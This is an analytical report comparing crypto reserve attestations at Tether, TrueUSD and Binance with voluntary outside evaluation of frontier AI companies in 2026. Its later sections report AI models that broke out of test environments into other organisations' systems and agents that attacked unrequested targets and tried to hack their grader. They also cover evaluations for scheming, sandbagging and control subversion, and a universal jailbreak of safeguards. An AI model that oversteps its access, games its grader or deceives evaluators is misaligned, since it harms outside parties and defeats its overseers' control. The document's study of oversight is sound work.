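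| In agreed-upon procedures, nobody vouches that the steps are sufficient. | Mazars made no representation about whether they were appropriate. |

The first warning applies only partly to Binance's report, and several press accounts wrongly implied that Mazars had ignored liabilities altogether. The fourth warning applies to any report on a single date, including an audited balance sheet.

The staff also warned that providers follow different standards, so their reports may not be comparable. They applied the warning even to reports that claim to give reasonable assurance. This is harsher than the accounting standards suggest, since an examination gives as much assurance as an audit.

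Paul Munter, the SEC's chief accountant, warned accounting firms in *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work* (27 July 2023) that they could face legal liability for misleading statements about their work. He called it false to suggest that non-audit work is on a par with an audit. If a firm learns that its client is misdescribing the work, he said, it should consider a "noisy withdrawal", in which it publicly dissociates itself from the client and, if that is not enough, informs the SEC. Better still, the firm can limit how the client may use words such as "audit" in the initial contract.

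Munter also warned that some firms were taking small consulting jobs from young crypto companies they hoped to audit later, which could compromise their independence. If the company later tries to register with the SEC, the earlier work may disqualify the firm as its auditor. His statement expressed the views of SEC staff and had no legal force. The next month, the SEC's investor education office repeated the main warning to the public (Atwood, 2023).

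Mazars' exit only partly met Munter's standard for a noisy withdrawal. The firm told the public that its reports were not audits, but it blamed the way the public understood them and did not publicly correct Binance's use of the word "audit."

### How customers responded

Customers as a group seem to have been less put off than the accountants. Ding, Ding and Lin (2025), in *From CeFi to DeFi*, used Ethereum blockchain records to study what people did after FTX collapsed. They collected 1,114 exchange addresses, found 32 million wallets that had dealt with them, and grouped these wallets into about 8 million users. They compared users who had more than half of their assets on exchanges with similar users who had less, leaving out FTX customers.

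The more exposed users cut their transactions by 22.6% immediately after the collapse, but most returned to exchanges within three months. Activity rose by 0.33 transactions per user on exchanges that published a proof of reserves and fell by 0.59 on the others. Ding and colleagues consider this trust in proofs of reserves misplaced, since a company can disclose its assets and still owe more than it owns.

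The result does not isolate the effect of the reports. Exchanges chose whether to publish, and those that did may have attracted users for other reasons. Users were also moving from small exchanges to large ones in the same period. The study compares exchanges that published any proof of reserves with those that published none, so it can't show whether an accounting firm's name made a difference.

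One day's prices offer weak evidence that traders cared when an accounting firm left. On the day Mazars announced its pause, bitcoin fell by as much as 2.8% and BNB, a token closely tied to Binance, by as much as 4.8%. But there was so much other bad news about crypto that week that it could also explain the falls.

### Who publishes reserve reports now

Exchanges kept publishing reserve reports after the accountants left, and Hacken, the security firm that found the bug in Binance's proof system, took over most of the checking. The table draws on Spark's *Crypto Proof of Reserves*, Spark's August 2026 tracker and CryptoPotato's *CryptoQuant Names the Most Transparent Exchange for Reserves*.

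| Exchange | Reserve reports in 2026 | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| OKX, Bybit, KuCoin | Monthly | Hacken |
| Crypto.com | Regular | Hacken |
| Kraken | Quarterly | The Network Firm |
| Binance | Periodic, more than 40 so far | Binance publishes its own proofs, with open-source code |
| BitMEX | Biweekly | BitMEX itself |
| Coinbase, Gemini, Bitstamp | None | Large accounting firms audit their financial statements |

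The entry for Binance is uncertain because Hacken's *Proof of Reserves Verification* lists Binance as a client. CryptoQuant, a data company that ranks exchanges by transparency, scored Binance lower than Bybit (75.2 points versus 93.2), partly because Binance has no full independent audit. Deribit, a derivatives exchange, was due to stop publishing reserve reports in September 2026.

Kraken, a former Armanino client, now uses the firm that Armanino's former staff founded. Bybit (2026) announced that Hacken had verified its 36th report, which showed that on 27 May the exchange held $5.89 billion of the stablecoin USDT against $5.55 billion owed to users, a ratio of 106%. The old confusion over names continues with the new examiners. Hacken describes its service as "technical verification", but when OKX announced its 28th report in February 2025, it called Hacken a "third-party auditor" and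 praised its "thorough audit process".

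## How can an accurate attestation mislead?

Suppose a company has issued 100 tokens and promises to buy each one back for $1. An accountant checks its bank account and correctly reports a balance of $100. That report could still mislead the token holders in six ways:

1. The report covers only part of what the company owes. The company also owes a lender $40, and the lender can claim it from the same account.
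2. The report describes only one moment. Of the $100, $60 arrived this morning and will leave tomorrow.
3. The report covers only one company or one kind of asset. A sister company with the same owners has run out of money and is about to borrow the $100.
4. The report relies on facts that the client supplied. The company told the accountant that it had issued 100 tokens, but it has issued 130.
5. The report covers what the company holds, but not the controls over it. One manager can send the whole balance anywhere without a second signature.
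6. The company advertises the report as more than it is. Its website says that auditors have verified the reserves.

Mazars' report on Binance had several of these gaps, since it covered only bitcoin at one moment and Binance's chief executive called it audited. Partial coverage was common. Castle Island, a venture capital firm that defends reserve reports, counted eleven large exchanges that had obtained one since FTX collapsed, and on average the reports covered 73% of each exchange's assets (*Proof of Reserves for Policymakers*). Exaggerated labels were common enough for SEC staff to list examples, such as "GAAP audit" and "Valuation Audit".

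Most reserve reports are hard to check afterwards because outsiders never see the bank records. Tether and TrueUSD, two stablecoins (tokens meant to stay worth one dollar), are exceptions because investigators compared each issuer's public claims with what it held.

### Tether in 2017: money in on the day

Until February 2019, Tether's website described each token as "always backed 1-to-1 by traditional currency held in our reserves". The same people own and manage Tether and Bitfinex, a crypto exchange. In March 2017 the US bank Wells Fargo stopped clearing payments for both companies, according to ACAMS's *New York Settlement Outlines Cryptocurrency's Early Banking Odyssey*. For the next six months Tether had no regular bank account. Its general counsel kept up to $61.5 million for it in a trust account, and Bitfinex held another $382 million for Tether in an account that also contained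 Bitfinex's own money and its customers' money. By mid-September there were about 442 million tokens in circulation, and people online doubted that Tether could back them.

Tether hired Friedman LLP, a New York accounting firm, to compare its bank balances with the number of tokens at 8 p.m. on 15 September. Tether then published the firm's *Memorandum Regarding Consulting Services Performed* (2017). CoinDesk later reported that the memo showed at least $440 million in the bank, enough to back every token.

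The balance was real, but most of the money had arrived less than a day earlier. Tether opened a new account on 15 September, and Bitfinex moved $382,064,782 into it the same day, according to the *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, issued in October 2021 by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US markets regulator. Before the transfer, the trust account could have covered at most 14% of the tokens. Tether had chosen the attestation date, and its principals knew it in advance.

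The New York Attorney General also investigated both companies and settled with them in February 2021. Her office concluded that nobody reading Tether's statements would have known the money had "only been placed in Tether's account as of the very morning" of the check, according to The Block's *Bitfinex, Tether settle with New York's Attorney General for $18.5 million* (2021).

The memo misled readers mainly through gap 2 (one moment). Gap 3 (one company) also contributed, because Friedman did not examine Bitfinex. If Friedman had picked an earlier date without warning, it would have found the shortfall. Even on the chosen date, a statement for the new account should have shown one enormous deposit on its first day. Friedman received bank statements, but its procedures did not cover anything before 8 p.m., and it did not review the terms of the accounts.

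Neither company called this an audit. Friedman wrote that the memo was solely for Tether's management and that nobody else should rely on it. When Tether published the memo in its *Transparency Update*, it told readers that the work was neither an audit nor an attestation, and that Friedman was working on an audit of Tether's past balance sheets. Friedman never completed a full audit, and the two firms parted in January 2018. The disclaimers described the type of work correctly, but none mentioned the transfer.

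### Tether in 2018: money out the next day

Tether's next examiner, the law firm Freeh, Sporkin & Sullivan (2018), avoided the problem with the date by picking 1 June 2018 without telling Tether. It got sworn statements from Tether's two banks, and had Tether's chief financial officer and general counsel swear to the number of tokens before they learned what the banks had told the firm. The banks confirmed $2,545 million, against 2,538 million tokens. The CFTC did not dispute these figures in its order.

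The review had other weaknesses. A partner at the firm sat on the advisory board of one of the banks, and Tether had found the firm through him. The lawyers assumed the banks' confirmations were correct (gap 4, facts supplied by others). They also examined only Tether, although the trouble was at Bitfinex.

By July 2018 Bitfinex had more than 80% of its money, over $1 billion, at Crypto Capital, a payment processor in Panama, and was struggling to get it out. Its contact there said authorities in Poland and Portugal had frozen more than $500 million. In August and September Tether sent Bitfinex $400 million to help, without announcing it. Bitfinex repaid this about a month later by returning 400 million tokens. On 15 October Tether announced that the law firm had confirmed full backing after a "random date balance inspection". That was accurate for 1 June, but Tether announced it after sending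 Bitfinex the $400 million, and the inspection did not cover the months in between.

On 1 November Tether published a letter from Deltec, a bank in the Bahamas. Deltec confirmed that Tether's account had contained $1,831,322,828 the day before, when just under 1.8 billion tokens were in circulation. The letter had an illegible signature with no name, and Deltec accepted no liability for it. Tether announced that its tokens were fully backed by dollars "safely deposited in our bank accounts".

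On 2 November Tether began moving money from its account to Bitfinex again, according to FX News Group's *Bitfinex and Tether ordered to end all trading activity with New Yorkers*. ACAMS puts that month's total at $475 million, based on the New York settlement, while the CFTC puts it at $625 million, so between a quarter and a third of the balance in the letter was transferred. In return, Tether got a matching credit at Crypto Capital, where the money was probably out of reach. The companies did not finalize a loan agreement until March 2019. Bitfinex had repaid the loan in full by January 2021.

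The letter's main weakness was again that it covered only one moment (gap 2), and a better-chosen date would not have helped. A report dated 1 November cannot reveal a transfer on 2 November. An examiner could still have found the warning signs by reading three months of bank statements, which would have shown the earlier $400 million going to Bitfinex. The examiner could also have asked who had to approve such a transfer (gap 5, controls). The same people ran both companies, so Bitfinex's managers could in effect lend themselves Tether's reserves. Detecting the November transfers would have required a second check some weeks later.

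### How often Tether was fully backed

The CFTC compared Tether's bank balances with its tokens for every day from 2 September 2016 to 1 November 2018. The balances fell short on 573 of the 791 days, so Tether was fully backed by cash in its own accounts only 27.6% of the time.

This shows how much depends on who picks the date. Suppose an examiner had picked n of those days at random and checked the same accounts. The chance of finding at least one shortfall is:

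**1 − (218 ÷ 791)^n**

Checking Tether's reserves on one random day gives a 72% chance of finding a shortfall. Checking on two random days raises the chance to 92%, and three raises it to 98%. Tether could make the chance close to zero by choosing the day itself and moving money into its reserves before the check.

The CFTC counted only money in accounts in Tether's own name or held in trust for it, so the 27.6% does not mean that the reserves were missing for the rest of the time. Tether had some of its reserves at Bitfinex and elsewhere, and it counted money that others owed it. It told the CFTC that it had never failed to redeem a token. Tether paid the CFTC $41 million, and the two companies paid New York $18.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Their lawyer stressed that New York had not found that Tether ever issued unbacked tokens. But Tether had promised customers currency in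 its own reserves, and a claim on a struggling sister company is much riskier than currency.

The CFTC also described controls that none of the three published documents had assessed. Until at least 2018, Tether tracked its bank balances mainly in a spreadsheet that staff updated by hand. In a 2016 internal chat, its chief strategy officer asked, "how often does the bank balance get updated?" Tether and Bitfinex had at least 51 arrangements under which other parties held or received their funds, only 22 of them with formal contracts. An examiner who asked to see the contract behind every balance would have quickly noticed the missing ones.

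### TrueUSD: frequent reports, same wrong description

More frequent reports should reduce the problem of relying on a single date. TrueCoin, the company that launched TrueUSD in 2018, hired accounting firms for "real-time" attestations, with up-to-date figures for its reserves and tokens. On 2 December 2020, the published report showed about $332.5 million in trust accounts against 302.1 million tokens. According to a footnote, the dollar balance included "short-term, highly liquid investments" that TrueCoin could readily turn into cash.

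In a September 2024 complaint, the SEC (2024) alleged that this description was false. Since 2020 TrueCoin had been putting some of the reserves into an offshore fund that financed commodity trade. The fund's offering document called its shares speculative and warned that investors could lose most or all of their money. The fund aimed to pay investors back only once a quarter, so getting cash out could take months. The reports valued the investment at cost, so $100 million put into the fund counted as $100 million even if the fund could not repay it.

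TrueCoin sold the TrueUSD business to an offshore company in December 2020 but helped run it until 2023. The new owner put more money into the fund, and by March 2022 the investment had reached $565 million, about 37% of the face value of all tokens. In August 2022 the owner asked for as much of the money back as possible. By October the fund had failed to pay on time. On 3 March 2023 a TrueCoin director complained to the investment adviser that nearly $150 million was overdue. On 27 March the same director signed another holdings report that described the reserves as highly liquid, though it now also mentioned investments to generate yield. At the time, the fund made up about 24% of the reserves.

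A fund that isn't paying becomes a larger share of the reserves as people redeem their tokens for cash, even if it starts at only a quarter. Suppose 100 $1 tokens are backed by $76 in cash and $24 in such a fund. The first 76 tokens redeemed are paid in full, and the other 24 are then backed only by the fund. Something similar probably happened at TrueUSD, which had several large redemptions after July 2023. By September 2024, the fund made up more than 99% of its remaining reserves.

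The accountants' totals could be right even though they were mislabeled, so this case belongs mainly under gap 4 (facts supplied by the client). More frequent reports did not help, because each one repeated the same description. An accountant would have had to ask the fund for its redemption terms or make a test withdrawal, and then value the investment at what it could be sold for, to catch the problem. If the published figures had listed the fund separately, readers could have asked about it.

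TrueUSD's marketing was also an example of gap 6 (advertising). TrustToken, a sister company of TrueCoin, linked to the attestation reports on its website and described TrueUSD as "fully collateralized". In March 2021 it also claimed that other programs could automatically verify that dollars backed each token. TrueCoin and TrustToken settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC.

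### What readers take from an assurance report

A limited report does little harm if people read it as limited. Experiments suggest that many don't.

Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, gave participants either a limited or a reasonable assurance report. Some reports included a "contrasting statement", which compares the amount of evidence and assurance with that of the other type of report. Without these statements, participants could not tell the two levels apart. The rules at the time required the statement only in limited assurance reports, and with that arrangement only the better-informed participants noticed the difference. When both types of report included one, less informed participants noticed the difference too.

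Readers also overestimate how much an auditor has checked. *Another Piece of the “Expectations Gap”* surveyed professional and nonprofessional investors and found that many in both groups believed auditors had checked information outside the financial statements, such as material on a company's website. The professionals were better at identifying which parts of an annual report had been audited. There was also some evidence that investors used certain kinds of information more often when they thought an auditor had checked it. This matters for reserve reports because people may act on a wrong belief about what was checked.

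*Does level of CPA firm assurance affect investing decisions?* (2019) reports an experiment in which participants saw financial statements with no accountant's involvement, a compilation, a review or an audit. The more assurance there was, the less risky they thought the investment, so people can rank these engagements at least roughly. But they also thought the investment less risky with a compilation than with no accountant involved, even though in a compilation the accountant only helps to put the company's figures in order and gives no assurance on them. An accountant's name seems to reassure people even when the accountant has checked nothing.

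None of these studies tested reserve reports on crypto customers, who may be more suspicious or less experienced than the participants. The closest study is *Cryptoasset Regulation and Consumer Decision-Making*, an online experiment by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA. Its researchers suggested that regulation might act as a "stamp of approval" for a crypto product, but did not test this.

### Can a limited report be worse than none?

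An example with invented numbers shows how an accurate attestation could mislead. Of 100 exchanges, 80 are sound and 20 are not. All the sound exchanges can get a good limited report, but so can 14 of the unsound ones, because they choose the report's date and scope. Only one unsound exchange would pass a full audit.

| What a customer knows | Actual chance that the exchange is sound | What a customer who mistakes the report for an audit believes |
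|---|---|---|
| No report | 80% | 80% |
| A good limited report | 85% (80 of 94) | 99% (80 of 81) |

Suppose customers deposit money only if they are at least 90% sure that an exchange is sound, and they stay away when there is no report. If exchanges publish limited reports, customers who understand them still stay away, but those who mistake them for audits deposit their savings. About one in seven of these depositors has picked an unsound exchange, so as a group they would have been better off without the reports.

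The usual reply is that informed readers can discount a limited report. In the example, a customer who reads the report correctly moves from 80% to 85%, a small gain. The IAASB standard for agreed-upon procedures relies on such readers to draw their own conclusions. If they do it well, extra information can't leave them worse off, and banning limited reports would only deprive them of it.

Such readers exist. When Tether published the Deltec letter, which had fewer than 100 words, commentators scrutinized every one, according to CoinDesk's *Here's What 3 Lawyers Have to Say About That Cryptic Tether Letter* (2018). Exchange customers could also be hard to impress, since they kept withdrawing from Crypto.com and OKX after both published their holdings.

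But readers can learn from a disclaimer only that something may be missing, not what it is or how much it matters. Critics of the Deltec letter could see that the bank accepted no liability, but not that $400 million had already gone to Bitfinex and come back, or that more would leave the next day. Readers of Friedman's memo could see that it covered a single evening, and a cautious reader might have guessed that Tether had tidied up its accounts beforehand. Only a very suspicious one would have guessed that Tether's own accounts had held no cash for 86% of the tokens that morning. So even informed readers can discount an attestation too little, although they are still better protected than people who see only the headline.

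A limited report can also do harm by replacing a better one. Tether's founding white paper promised regular professional audits. Instead, the company published an accountant's memo, a law firm's review and a bank letter within fourteen months, and in 2018 it said audits were unobtainable. By October 2021 it had still not completed one. Each substitute gave Tether something to publish when people asked for an audit, though nobody can show that it would have found an auditor without them.

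Partial assurance is therefore worse than none for some readers and some companies, but not in general. The law firm's review gave customers evidence that Tether had enough dollars on one day that Tether had not chosen. A ban on limited reports would also have suppressed that evidence. New York instead required Tether to publish the categories of assets behind its tokens, including any loans to affiliated companies. Honest disclosures of that kind would have revealed the money Bitfinex owed and the fund behind TrueUSD.

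## What outside evaluation have frontier AI companies agreed to?

Tether's law firm chose a good date for its review but missed the trouble at Bitfinex because it examined only Tether. Outside checks on AI companies can also miss problems that lie beyond what the examiner looks at, so it matters what the company lets the examiner see and what the examiner publishes.

Frontier AI companies have accepted several kinds of outside check, all voluntary. Outside organizations and governments test some models before release. Other organizations review companies' methods, and since late 2026 some have started working inside OpenAI. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but they have published little about what those auditors will do.

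### Tests before release

The most familiar check is a test of a new model shortly before its public release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company has arranged such tests since it launched GPT-4. An outside organization receives an early copy of the model, applies its own methods and reports on one dangerous ability or tendency. For GPT-5, evaluators tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, scheme against its developers, plan laboratory work or help with cyberattacks.

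These evaluators have more access than customers do. OpenAI gave them some of its own test results and, where the work required it, a version of the model with fewer safeguards. If the model refuses every request, testers can't find out what it could do without safeguards. Some evaluators could also read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. They can reveal "sandbagging", where a model recognizes a test and deliberately performs poorly.

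The system card, a document that the company publishes with the model, usually summarizes the results. Sometimes the evaluator also publishes a longer report, after OpenAI has reviewed it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a recent example. In July 2026 Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. It compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints, copies that OpenAI had saved before the release.

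OpenAI also asks individual experts to try its models. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel tested its own biological scenarios on a version that answers any request, even harmful ones. The experts scored how much the model would help someone with their expertise, compared with a novice. OpenAI used these scores as evidence in its own assessment and drew the conclusion itself.

### Reviews of a company's methods

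Some experiments are too large for an outside organization to repeat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It then sent its methods and results to outside reviewers, who spent several weeks on them and recommended changes. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

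The gpt-oss reviewers could object to the method itself, whereas Mazars did not say whether the steps in its Binance report were appropriate. But the reviewers relied on experiments that OpenAI had run, much as Mazars relied on scripts that Binance's staff had run.

METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, has reviewed companies as a whole. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which confidential facts it could disclose, and METR then published a joint report.

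METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. It can therefore cover models used only by the company's staff, which pre-release tests would miss or reach late. The report also drew on an exercise in which outsiders tested safeguards from inside a company, so embedded work had already begun on a small scale.

### Voluntary government testing

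Companies also let government bodies, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. AISI found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, a 32-step task that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

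AISI also tested the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from such abilities. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards. OpenAI changed them and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

The test was useful because it led OpenAI to fix a serious fault. But the public had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked, so the most important claim about the released product was in effect a management representation. Transformer's editor argued that companies should no longer have the final say over such releases.

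Under an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could give national security agencies up to 30 days of access to their most cyber-capable systems before release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

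### The summer's incidents and the September pledges

Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing. Anthropic eventually reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

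The best-known incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ball (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on whether the company's monitors cover everything and on how staff respond to a warning, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

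Apollo had a stake in this conclusion, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, made much the same diagnosis in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which says that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, although the risks depend on how companies use and govern the models internally.

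On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks. But in a passage that Ball quotes, Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a freedom that crypto exchanges also had over their reserve reports.

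OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research understood the companies' pledges to cover training, evaluation and deployment.

Neither pledge settled how long the evaluators would stay, what they would examine or what they could publish. GovAI proposed some answers on 21 September. It recommended that embedded assessments cover at least three areas:

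- how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally
- what security controls and permissions those agents have
- whether the models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended

GovAI also wanted the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The next day, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles of its own for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles include giving OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

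### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is part of SpaceX, so later government statements list SpaceX as the signatory.

The accord commits each company to four layers of "controls and audits", in the wording that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces:

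1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
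4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside examiners, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord is more ambitious than the crypto reports in one respect, because the outsider mainly examines the company's controls, which Mazars did not assess at Binance.

But the phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers different kinds of work. An auditor judges against a standard, while an evaluator may only run tests and describe the results. The accord contains no standard for judging whether a control works well enough, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, according to Mascellino.

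A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump argued that the companies would police one another because their own survival was at stake if something went wrong. Crypto exchanges also risked collapse if customers lost confidence, yet many published only narrow reserve reports.

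Outside experts disagreed about the approach. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the hacking incidents. The article adds that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. The accord left open the possibility of making them law later.

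Trump put a task force in charge, the Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's current term for AI. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force started work in mid-October and told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

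### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organizations whose staff would assess the company's models and safeguards from the inside. Depending on the task, the assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Their work focuses on models during training and internal use, stages that pre-release tests tend to miss.

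Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the company's control over them or over their successors. As quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI divides the work into four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behavior.
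- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

This has the basic form of an attestation. But three of the four claims are that something did not or does not happen, which is much harder to establish than a bank balance. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other claims. Both will list questions that Apollo could not assess.

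METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score, so it may learn to cheat if cheating raises its score. The assessment covers only that run, but METR sets its own priorities. It can sample checkpoints and read records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed to test the monitors again.

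Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work starting in early December. Its staff will review selected tests that look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Transluce will publish results only for released models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

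Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He has a point, since the main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models, and public assurance is secondary.

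These tasks mostly fall into two of the areas GovAI recommended, alignment and monitoring. They include less work on the permissions and security controls of OpenAI's internal agents, even though the summer's incidents involved models entering systems they were not supposed to. Apollo's and Transluce's assessments also have fixed lengths, while GovAI wanted continuous ones.

The program falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and several researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its agreement with Transluce gives some support to that expectation, since both sides intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and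 broader access. Mowshowitz criticized the gap but welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to run one.

OpenAI's rules also let Apollo publish what an employee tells it only if Apollo establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides a "formal attestation". An accountant would call this a management representation rather than an attestation, because it comes from the company being examined.

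### Anthropic and the other signatories

Anthropic promised evaluators permanent access, while OpenAI has begun with a pilot. Permanent access keeps a company from choosing a flattering date to be examined, as Tether did in 2017. But it doesn't determine how much evaluators can see on any given day, or how much of that they can publish.

In November, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up the development of its own models. According to NPR, the report prompted concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help. An outside evaluator's findings therefore became part of the public debate, even though no law required Anthropic to give an outside evaluator access. The same month, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps Anthropic had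 already taken towards them.

Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia have signed the accord and accepted its deadlines. Meta has disclosed a testing incident, and after the signing Zuckerberg described a system of internal risk reviews and external auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be the only signatories that have publicly committed to embedded assessments, so the accord's promise of an outside examiner is a bigger change for the other four.

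### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord originally had no dates. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published the following schedule that evening, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Step for each company | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
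| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent directors meet and review its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments remain voluntary. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The commitment on the board committee is weaker still, because the companies will only "aim" to hold the meeting.

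The description of the auditor's job has also changed. In September, the outsider was to assess whether a company's controls worked. In the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring is an ongoing operational task, while assessing the controls means checking the people and systems that do the monitoring. An auditor that did both would be reviewing its own work. The White House may have been summarizing loosely, and the accord's original wording still stands.

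The White House statement named no auditors. OpenAI has come closest to naming one, because it presents its November agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, and the accord allows an "evaluator". METR's planned test of OpenAI's monitors fits the third layer best, since it would examine whether a control works. But OpenAI says its first assessments are about alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they are unlikely to show whether its controls against biological or chemical misuse by customers work. The accord covers those threats too.

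The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards for controls are due. In the warehouse example, this would be like hiring someone to count the crates before deciding whether an empty one counts. Hiring the auditor early could help if the auditor pushes for stricter standards, but the companies have promised only "internal" standards, so each can still write its own.

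None of the deadlines is for finishing an audit or publishing a result. A company could meet every deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, adopting its standards in January and having its board committee meet, all before the auditor has examined any controls.

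## What do outside evaluations of AI companies leave unexamined?

Outside evaluations of AI companies have versions of the six gaps in the reports on Tether and Binance. An evaluator can describe a model correctly and still leave readers too confident in the company that built it. Apollo Research and METR have designed work that narrows some of the gaps, though a dispute with OpenAI in early December put Apollo's work in doubt.

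### What the tests cover

A reserve report can list a company's coins but omit some of its debts. An AI evaluation can similarly test a model without examining how the company uses it (gap 1). In November 2025, OpenAI defined third-party assessments as evaluations "conducted on frontier models" that help confirm its claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The definition did not mention who monitors a model that only staff can use, or how they respond to alarms.

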